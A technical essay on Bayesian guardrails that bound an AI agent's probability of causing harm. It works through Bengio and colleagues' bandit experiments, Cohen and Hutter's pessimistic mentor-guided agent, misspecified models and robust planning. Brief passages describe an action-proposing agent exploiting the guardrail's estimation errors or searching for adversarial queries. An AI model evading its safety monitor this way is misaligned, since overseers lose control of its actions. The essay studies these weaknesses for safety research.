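Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and learns about them from the rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. Each feature is worth either one point or nothing, according to a list hidden from the agent. An arm's reward is the number of valuable features it has, plus normal noise with variance 1. Ten features allow 1,024 possible lists, and each list is a theory. The simulation draws the arms' features and the hidden list at random for every episode.

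The agent starts with a uniform prior over the theories, updates it after every reward, and chooses arms with higher expected rewards more often. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set this threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1 (own calculation), so the best arms are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm that averages 2 points has a 1.7% chance of causing an explosion, compared with 81% for an arm that averages 5 (own calculation).

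An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold C, and if no arm is left the episode ends. The comparison covered four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

- one that takes the highest harm in the retained set
- one that uses the cautious theory from the rule for independent data, although these data aren't independent
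- one that uses the average forecast
- one that cheats by using the true theory

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when C was small, but many at C = 0.1. The deaths at C = 0.1 come from the threshold itself, because a 10% risk at every step compounds to a 93% risk over 25 steps. To keep the total risk below 5%, C would have to be about 0.2% (own calculation). The guardrail that used the average forecast had no deaths at small values of C but frequent deaths at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

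Results for the retained set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the set was small and the guardrail rejected few arms, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 episodes began to end so early that reward fell again. With α near 0, the set was large and the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low, even at large values of C. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the average forecast, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as a large retained set.

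The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it is vacuous once α is above about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. At that level the guardrail starts with all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature is valuable. With C = 0.1 it then allows only arms with at most two features present. In 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, so those episodes end before the first step. In the rest, evidence comes in too slowly to help much, since an agent picking arms at random would need about 40 steps to rule out a theory that is wrong about a single feature (own calculation).

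In another experiment, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pick arms at random, without rejections or explosions, and counted how often the bound held, meaning that it was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true chance of harm was 50%, the bound from a small set of retained theories was usually too low. One likely reason is that under most theories an arm is only moderately dangerous, so a small set tends to leave out the few theories under which it is very dangerous. A developer who reported only how often the bound held overall would miss the failures that matter most, just as average accuracy concealed the errors on waterbirds photographed on land.

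The experiment's conditions are favorable in other ways too. The true theory is always among the 1,024, the prior matches the way the simulation draws the hidden list, and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

The guardrail only vetoes actions that another system proposes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build similar caution into the agent itself. Their agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. With β = 0.9, the agent would retain A, B and C from the table above.

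Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

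Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is a positive constant that depends on E.

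The proof uses a doomsday version of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so the doomsday model's posterior stays at c times the true model's. By the supermartingale argument, the true model's posterior probably never falls very low, so neither does the doomsday model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the doomsday model into account. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

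This result doesn't require anyone to define harm. The agent avoids a catastrophe because it is new, provided that a program of limited complexity could recognize it. For the same reason, the agent may avoid a harmless or useful event until the mentor has brought it about.

The agent has to be extremely cautious. Suppose the true model has a prior of 1/1,024 and its doomsday version is 1,000 times less probable. To keep the risk below 5%, the agent has to consider models covering all but about 5 parts in 100 million of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the agent learn from the mentor for a period. If this raises the true model's probability to 50%, the share of the posterior the agent can ignore rises to 25 parts in a million (own calculation). They acknowledge that their agent is computable in practice only for very simple classes of models, and their performance results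 don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

Bengio and colleagues say excessive caution is an open problem for their guardrail, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. They think a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could also help with this.

### Assumptions about approximation and about the truth

A realistic system couldn't list its theories and calculate their posteriors exactly. It would probably train a neural network to estimate them, and small errors could matter a great deal. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 is too coarse to determine whether a theory's posterior is above or below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues point out that the retained set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They leave open how to correct for such errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the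 actions hasn't learned to exploit them.

A later paper from LawZero, a non-profit research organization founded by Yoshua Bengio, discusses approximation at more length. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The network is "disinterested" in the sense that its training rewards agreement with that posterior, regardless of what happens when somebody uses the predictions.

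The 2026 paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that the network's estimates converge to the posterior. It assumes that as training continues, the share of queries with an error above some limit goes to zero, and so does the limit. A user who knows the limit can allow for it. For example, if the estimates are off by at most two percentage points and the posterior probability of harm must stay below 5%, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 3%. The paper leaves the size of the error to future work.

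The assumption also covers only the kinds of query the system normally receives. The system may still make large errors on rare queries, and an agent looking for loopholes would search for those queries. Bengio and colleagues list adversarial queries among the problems their guarantee does not cover.

Their main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a network whose errors happen to let a harmful plan through. It says that

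probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized networks are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1% (own calculation).

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes such a harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a real network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A network that misunderstands one kind of message will probably misjudge many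 messages of that kind. Nobody can calculate C or R directly at present. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

This guardrail also uses the averaged forecast, whereas the 2024 one uses the highest probability of harm in a retained set of theories. It withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. This makes the guardrail more sensitive when the background risk is low. If the background risk is 0.1%, a theory with a posterior of 0.1% under which harm is certain raises the average to about 0.2%, which adds 0.7 to the log-odds. If the background risk is 10%, the same theory adds only 0.01 (own calculation).

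The theorem defines danger according to the posterior, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the posterior underestimates. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards is a separate question. Their prior gives every causal model a positive probability, but they also require at least one of the models to be correct for the posterior to be right in the long run. They consider it plausible that one is correct because their models can be computer programs of any length, which could express every known scientific theory.

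The 2024 bounds on harm and Cohen and Hutter's safety result both assume that the true theory has a positive prior probability. Including every possible program among the theories makes this assumption easier to believe but can make the guardrail very cautious. If the prior halves with every additional bit of program length, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For 95% confidence, the guardrail must then keep every theory with a posterior above about 4 × 10⁻³² (own calculation), and at least one of those theories will nearly always predict a disaster. If the true theory's prior is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the proofs give no bound.

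## What the guardrail needs when the true theory is missing

Any list of theories that people or neural networks can write down will probably omit the true one. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues remark that their result about the posterior "can be adapted to more general scenarios" where the true theory is missing. The candidates closest to the truth, those "with minimum relative entropy to" it, take the place of the true theory, and their combined posterior probability approaches one as data accumulate.

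The remark is right about the posterior, but it supports only a weaker harm bound. The original proof relied on the true theory having the highest posterior, and concluded that the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. If the closest theory has the highest posterior instead, the same steps show only that the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the closest one. The bound can therefore underestimate the harm if the closest theory does.

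In the accident example, the true rate was 1 in 10,000, and the two candidate rates were ten times too low and ten times too high. With equal priors, the high-rate theory is the cautious one at first, so the bound is ten times too high. After about 8,700 trials on average, the low-rate theory becomes the cautious one, and the bound is then ten times too low (own calculation). More data therefore make the bound invalid here, whereas they eventually made it valid when the true theory was on the list.

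How fast a theory loses probability depends on its divergence from the truth, not on which way it errs. A theory that exaggerates a danger therefore loses probability as fast as one that ignores it, if their divergences are equal.

### Two theories that tie

Bengio and colleagues' other bound, which covers data of any kind, drops the least probable theories and takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. It also fails in a simple case. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.5, and the only two theories put that probability at 0.4 and 0.6. They start out equally probable, and the guardrail drops any theory whose posterior probability falls below 1%.

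If one of the theories were true, the theorem would limit the chance that the guardrail ever drops it to 2%, because the cut-off of 1% is 2% of the prior. But the true harm probability is exactly halfway between the two theories' values, so the log-odds follow the same random walk as in the coin and evolutionary tree examples. At the 1,000th observation, the guardrail excludes the more cautious theory in about 36% of samples, and in those samples the bound is 0.4, below the true 0.5. The theorem covers all times at once, so it is fairer to compare its 2% with the chance that the guardrail drops the cautious theory at some point during those 1,000 observations, which is about 70% (own calculation).

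A lower cut-off only postpones the problem. At 0.01%, the theorem's limit on the failure rate would be 0.02%, but the cautious theory is still missing in 23% of samples after 1,000 observations. A random walk of this kind eventually reaches every level, so the guardrail will eventually drop the cautious theory at any cut-off above zero. The rule for independent data does no better, as its bound is 0.4 in about 49% of samples (own calculation).

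Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a case of this kind in their appendix. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, add that the posterior keeps oscillating regardless of the prior.

The theorem fails because it requires that the inverse of the true theory's posterior not rise in expectation. When both theories have a posterior of 50%, the inverse for the 0.6 theory is 2. Observing harm lowers it to 1.67, and observing no harm raises it to 2.5. If the true chance of harm were 60%, the expected value would stay at 2, but with a 50% chance it rises to 2.08 (own calculation). A small upward drift at every step is enough to remove the floor on the posterior.

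Theories that fit the existing data equally well, each with an error of only 0.1, can disagree much more about an action that nobody has tried. If the 0.6 theory gives the new action a 90% chance of harm and the 0.4 theory gives it 1%, the guardrail's verdict depends on whether the earlier observations happened to include slightly more or slightly fewer harms.

### Keeping both theories

Coarsening, which limits how much evidence any amount of data can provide, prevents most of these losses. With the coarsening parameter α set to 100, the standard deviation of the log-odds after 1,000 observations is 1.2 instead of 12.8. Dropping a theory at the 1% cut-off requires log-odds of 4.6. The table shows how often the guardrail has dropped the cautious theory (own calculation).

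| Observations | Standard deviation of log-odds, ordinary | Cautious theory dropped, ordinary | Standard deviation of log-odds, coarsened | Cautious theory dropped, coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 14% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 36% | 1.2 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 46% | 0.4 | practically never |

The coarsened log-odds vary most at about 100 observations and then settle towards zero, so both theories normally stay for good.

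This protection also covers theories that are almost equally close to the truth. With equal priors and α = 100, a theory's posterior probability falls below 1% in the long run only if the theory is at least 0.046 nats farther from the truth than its rival. The gap in the accident example is smaller than that, so both theories stay above 1% and the bound stays at the higher rate.

The same tolerance can also make the guardrail useless. Suppose one theory has the true accident rate of 1 in 10,000 and its rival puts the rate at 4%. The two are only 0.040 nats apart, so the rival's posterior stays at nearly 2% however many safe trials the developer records. A guardrail that blocks actions with a bound above 1% would block every action (own calculation). A larger α would remove the absurd rival sooner, but also useful cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover coarsened posteriors,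 so the choice of α has no guarantee.

### Truth between the predictions

When the guardrail keeps both theories, the bound in the example is 0.6 and the true probability of harm is 0.5, so the bound is valid even though neither theory is correct. In general, the highest prediction is safe whenever the true probability lies between the lowest and highest predictions of the theories that the guardrail keeps. None of these theories has to be correct, as long as at least one overestimates the probability of harm.

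This assumption can be reasonable when the world sometimes behaves as one theory says and sometimes as another, as when an infection rate changes during a lockdown, because the true probability is then always a mixture of the two predictions. It is less reasonable when all the theories come from the same source. Theories from a single neural network or a single team may all omit the same mechanism, and then all of them may underestimate the harm it causes. The assumption also has to hold separately for each proposed action, because the true probability may lie between two theories' predictions for one action and above both for the next.

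If the true probability in the example were 0.7, keeping both theories wouldn't help, because the higher one still says 0.6. The guardrail then needs an ambiguity set around each theory. With KL balls of radius r, the bound becomes

maximum over retained theories i: the maximum, over P with KL(P ‖ theory i) ≤ r, of P(harm).

A radius of 0.022 nats is just enough to raise a probability from 0.6 to 0.7. The same radius raises a predicted probability of harm from 0.1% to 1.3% (own calculation). The requirement is now much weaker. The list need not contain the true theory, as long as the guardrail keeps at least one theory whose prediction about the action in question is within r nats of the truth.

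The guardrail should keep several theories mostly because a single ball around the most probable one would have to be very large to give the same warnings. A theory that disagrees sharply with the most probable one may be several nats away from it, and a ball that large would include nearly everything. Small balls around a few very different theories cover the same warnings with far less excess caution, though they don't solve the problem of choosing r.

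### Contexts that rarely come up

A developer might try to estimate r by testing how well the best theory predicts new data. The trouble is that such tests usually report an average over all the situations, or contexts, in the data:

average divergence = sum over contexts of (share of cases in that context) × (divergence in that context).

Since divergence is never negative, the divergence in a single context can be as large as the average divided by the fraction of cases in which that context occurs. An average of only 0.001 nats still allows 1 nat in a context that comes up once in 1,000 cases. If the theory predicts a 0.1% chance of harm there, the true chance could be 22%. With the same prediction in a context that comes up less than once in 6,900 cases, harm could be certain (own calculation).

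The posterior has the same weakness, because it also depends on how well each theory fits all the data together. Suppose theory A is exact in every common context and makes this mistake only in the rare one, so its average divergence is 0.001 nats. Theory B is right about the rare context but is off by 0.002 nats everywhere else, about the same error as giving a fair coin a 53% chance of heads. Ordinary Bayes prefers A, and after about 4,600 observations it typically puts B below 1%. With α = 100, the average evidence never makes A more than about 1.1 times as probable as B, so a coarsened guardrail would keep B's warning (own calculation).

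The more direct remedy, if there are enough cases, is to measure the error in each context separately, as with the groups of bird photographs. The rare contexts probably matter most for a guardrail, since a system searching for a way to achieve its goal may steer into situations that were unusual in the data. A context that made up one case in 1,000 during training can make up half of the cases afterwards, which would raise the average divergence from 0.001 to 0.5 nats.

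### The closest theory depends on what the system does

The frequencies of the contexts also determine which theory is closest in the first place. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a theory of learning around this fact, mainly for economics. Their agents hold a model that may be misspecified, update it by Bayes' rule, and choose actions that determine what they observe next. For an agent that takes each action a with frequency σ(a), the closest candidate minimizes

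sum over actions a of σ(a) × KL( true consequences of a ‖ candidate's prediction for a ).

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and belief in which the behaviour is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its probability on the candidates that are closest given the behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. In one of their examples, a monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If the true relationship is curved, the best-fitting line depends on the prices the monopolist has charged, and the price that seems best depends on that line.

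Suppose, for example, that a vehicle's true braking distance in metres is the square of a tenth of its speed in km/h, so it needs 9 metres at 30 km/h and 36 metres at 60. In the vehicle's model, the distance is θ times the speed, plus normal noise. Its sensors reach 36 metres ahead, and it drives at the speed where its predicted braking distance is exactly 36 metres.

After many tests at 30 km/h, the closest candidate is θ = 0.3, which fits the test data perfectly. But it implies the vehicle can drive at 120 km/h, where the true braking distance is 144 metres. If the vehicle survives and refits its model to the latest trip alone, θ rises to 1.2 and it slows to 30 again. The equilibrium is 60 km/h, because refitting after a trip at 60 gives θ = 0.6, which again leads to a speed of 60 (own calculation).

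The vehicle is safe at the equilibrium but may not be safe before reaching it. Equilibria are also not always this simple. Esponda and Pouzo mention Nyarko's (1991) work on a special case of the monopolist's problem in which no single price is a steady state.

A guardrail is part of this loop because it determines which actions produce data. If it forbids speeds above 40 km/h during testing, the model learns only from slow driving. After the ban ends, the theory with the best record predicts a braking distance of at most 24 metres at 60 km/h, but the true figure is 36 (own calculation). The closest theory under the old restrictions therefore poorly predicts the effect of relaxing them.

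More varied testing has limited benefits. An agent with a correct model can keep false beliefs if it never experiments. Esponda and Pouzo stress that with a misspecified model, beliefs depend on the agent's actions even if it keeps experimenting. Tests split evenly between 30 and 60 km/h would give θ = 0.54, which overstates the braking distance at 30 and understates it at 60 (own calculation). Tests at several speeds would at least reveal that no single θ fits, which tests at one speed can't do.

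Their theory also excludes the most extreme kind of misspecification, in which an event occurs that every candidate gave probability zero. They show that an equilibrium may not exist without this assumption. The more immediate problem for a guardrail is that such an event would make Bayes' rule divide zero by zero. The developer should decide in advance what the guardrail does in that case, and stopping seems the obvious choice.

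### Planning for the worst transition

In the work Esponda and Pouzo review, agents never suspect that their model is wrong, whereas research on robust Markov decision processes allows for that possibility. A Markov decision process describes a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced each transition distribution with a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and planned for the worst case in that set.

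For a safety check, let W_k(s) be the worst-case probability of harm within k steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is itself harmful, and W_0 is zero for every other state. For the rest,

W_k(s) = minimum over actions a: the maximum, over P in the set U(s, a), of Σ P(s′) × W_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The planner computes W_1 for every state, uses it to compute W_2, and so on. When the sets are KL balls around the model's probabilities, robust planning costs only moderately more than ordinary planning.

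The recursion is exact only under an independence assumption called rectangularity, which means that the worst-case probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for any other. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without some assumption of this kind, the problem can become computationally intractable.

The assumption errs on the safe side, but it can be too cautious. Suppose the model gives each step a 0.1% chance of harm, which adds up to 9.5% over 100 steps. With a radius of 0.01 nats at every step, the opponent can raise the chance per step to 0.82% and the total to 56%. If the same 0.01 nats had to cover the errors of the whole path, the worst case would be only 14% (own calculation). The 56% figure is appropriate if the model may be wrong in a new way at every step, but much too high if the model has one fault that shows up in a few states.

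Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this excess because each of its world models stays the same for the whole future and the agent plans against the worst of them. But the list of models must then include one that is good enough from start to finish, whereas with a rectangular set, the truth can resemble one model in some states and another in others.

A rectangular set also suits the rare-context problem, because the planner can give each state and action its own radius. A common choice accounts for sampling error by shrinking the radius as the learner tries the action more often in that state, which leaves a wide set around rare situations. The vehicle tested 10,000 times at 30 km/h would rightly get a tiny radius at that speed. For a speed it has never tried, the radius should be large, but the number of tests can't determine how large.

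Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to learned models in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asking how many simulated transitions a learner needs to find a good robust plan. When the ambiguity sets use total variation, the learner needs no more than for an ordinary plan, and sometimes fewer. When they use the chi-squared divergence, another common measure, it can need far more. The choice of distance therefore affects how many transitions the learner needs as well as how cautious the plan is.

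*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses neural networks for systems with too many states to list. It trains a world model and a policy against each other on a fixed set of recorded data. Training pushes the model toward predictions under which the policy does badly, but the model must still fit the recorded transitions, so its predictions are pessimistic mostly in situations that the data don't cover. This is close to what a guardrail needs. But with neural networks the search for the worst model is only approximate, so it may miss a model worse than the one it finds.

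### When the world model is a simulator

Many world models are simulators. An epidemiologist can write a program that produces artificial outbreaks for any infection rate, but usually can't write down a formula for the probability of a real outbreak. In simulation-based inference, the analyst runs the program with many settings and looks for those whose output resembles the real data. Recent versions train a neural network on the simulations, then use it to estimate a posterior for the real observation. According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), a review of the field, these methods commonly assume that the simulator is accurate, which is frequently false in realistic applications.

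When the simulator is wrong, the closest settings may be misleading, as with any misspecified model. The network also hasn't been trained on data like the real data, and neural networks can give arbitrarily wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a survey, gives an example from Ward and co-authors (2022), in which a health service reports some weekend infections on the following Monday. The simulator doesn't include this delay, and that small difference biases the estimates.

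The standard tests of a trained network don't detect a wrong simulator, because they only check whether the network's posteriors are right for simulated data. Posterior predictive checks compare simulated data with the real observation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) calls them one of the few diagnostics sensitive to a wrong simulator. But either the simulator or the network could cause a failure, and passing isn't sufficient evidence that both are right.

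Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, are more sceptical. They found that a wrong simulator can produce posteriors that look legitimate, so they argue that checks based on those posteriors measure misspecification only indirectly. They instead check the data before computing a posterior. A neural network compresses each data set into a few summary numbers. Its training needs only simulated data and pushes the summaries of those data towards a normal distribution. The method flags a problem if the summaries of the real data lie far from that distribution, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy.

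They also compared the network's posterior with one from a slower standard method, for a psychological model of reaction times. The two agreed when the model was right but disagreed considerably when people's minds sometimes wandered and they responded late. Such a disagreement could serve as a second warning for a guardrail, but the slower method often isn't available because it needs the formula for the likelihood.

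All these methods depend on what the analyst chooses to measure. The survey notes that Schmitt and colleagues' alarm depends on the design of the summary network and the measure of discrepancy. A feature that the summaries leave out can't trigger it. Complicated models are also harder to test. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior with an alternative that becomes much wider when the model is wrong. In simulated regressions this exposed the wrong models, but detection was harder when there were many parameters to estimate.

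The rare context from earlier shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose the predicted chance of harm is 0.1% everywhere, which is right except in a context that makes up one case in 1,000, where the true chance is 22%. A developer has 10,000 cases and rejects the model if the data would have a probability below 5% under it. Counting all harms detects the error in about 17% of data sets, because the expected total rises only from 10 to 12. Counting harms in the rare context alone detects it in about 89% (own calculation), but the developer has to suspect that context beforehand.

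Storms pose the same problem. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes how a network could confidently underestimate the peak surge of a rare Category 5 storm, a "silent failure" that goes unnoticed unless somebody runs diagnostics. Some newer networks covered in the review can adapt to some kinds of misfit, but it concludes that no method fully solves the problem of a structurally wrong simulator.

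The convenient form of coarsening raises the likelihood to a power, which is awkward with a simulator because there is no formula for the likelihood. Schmitt and colleagues make this point about power posteriors in general. The original definition, based on the distance between simulated and real data, may suit simulators better because a program can estimate it by running the simulator many times.

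Other repairs model the misfit directly. Ward and co-authors add an explicit error between the simulated and real data. This error also indicates which features of the data the simulator gets wrong. According to the survey, the method works best with few features and depends on choosing a suitable error model.

*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* instead uses a small set of real cases in which somebody has measured the true settings to learn how to match real data to simulated data. The survey points out that, unusually, this method's estimate moves back towards the prior as the number of simulations used for matching grows. The method errs towards too little confidence, which may suit a guardrail if the prior gives enough weight to dangerous settings.

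Both detection and this kind of calibration require real measurements from the conditions that matter. The vehicle that has driven only at 30 km/h would pass every check described here, because its straight-line model fits those data perfectly. Only a braking distance measured at another speed could expose the error.
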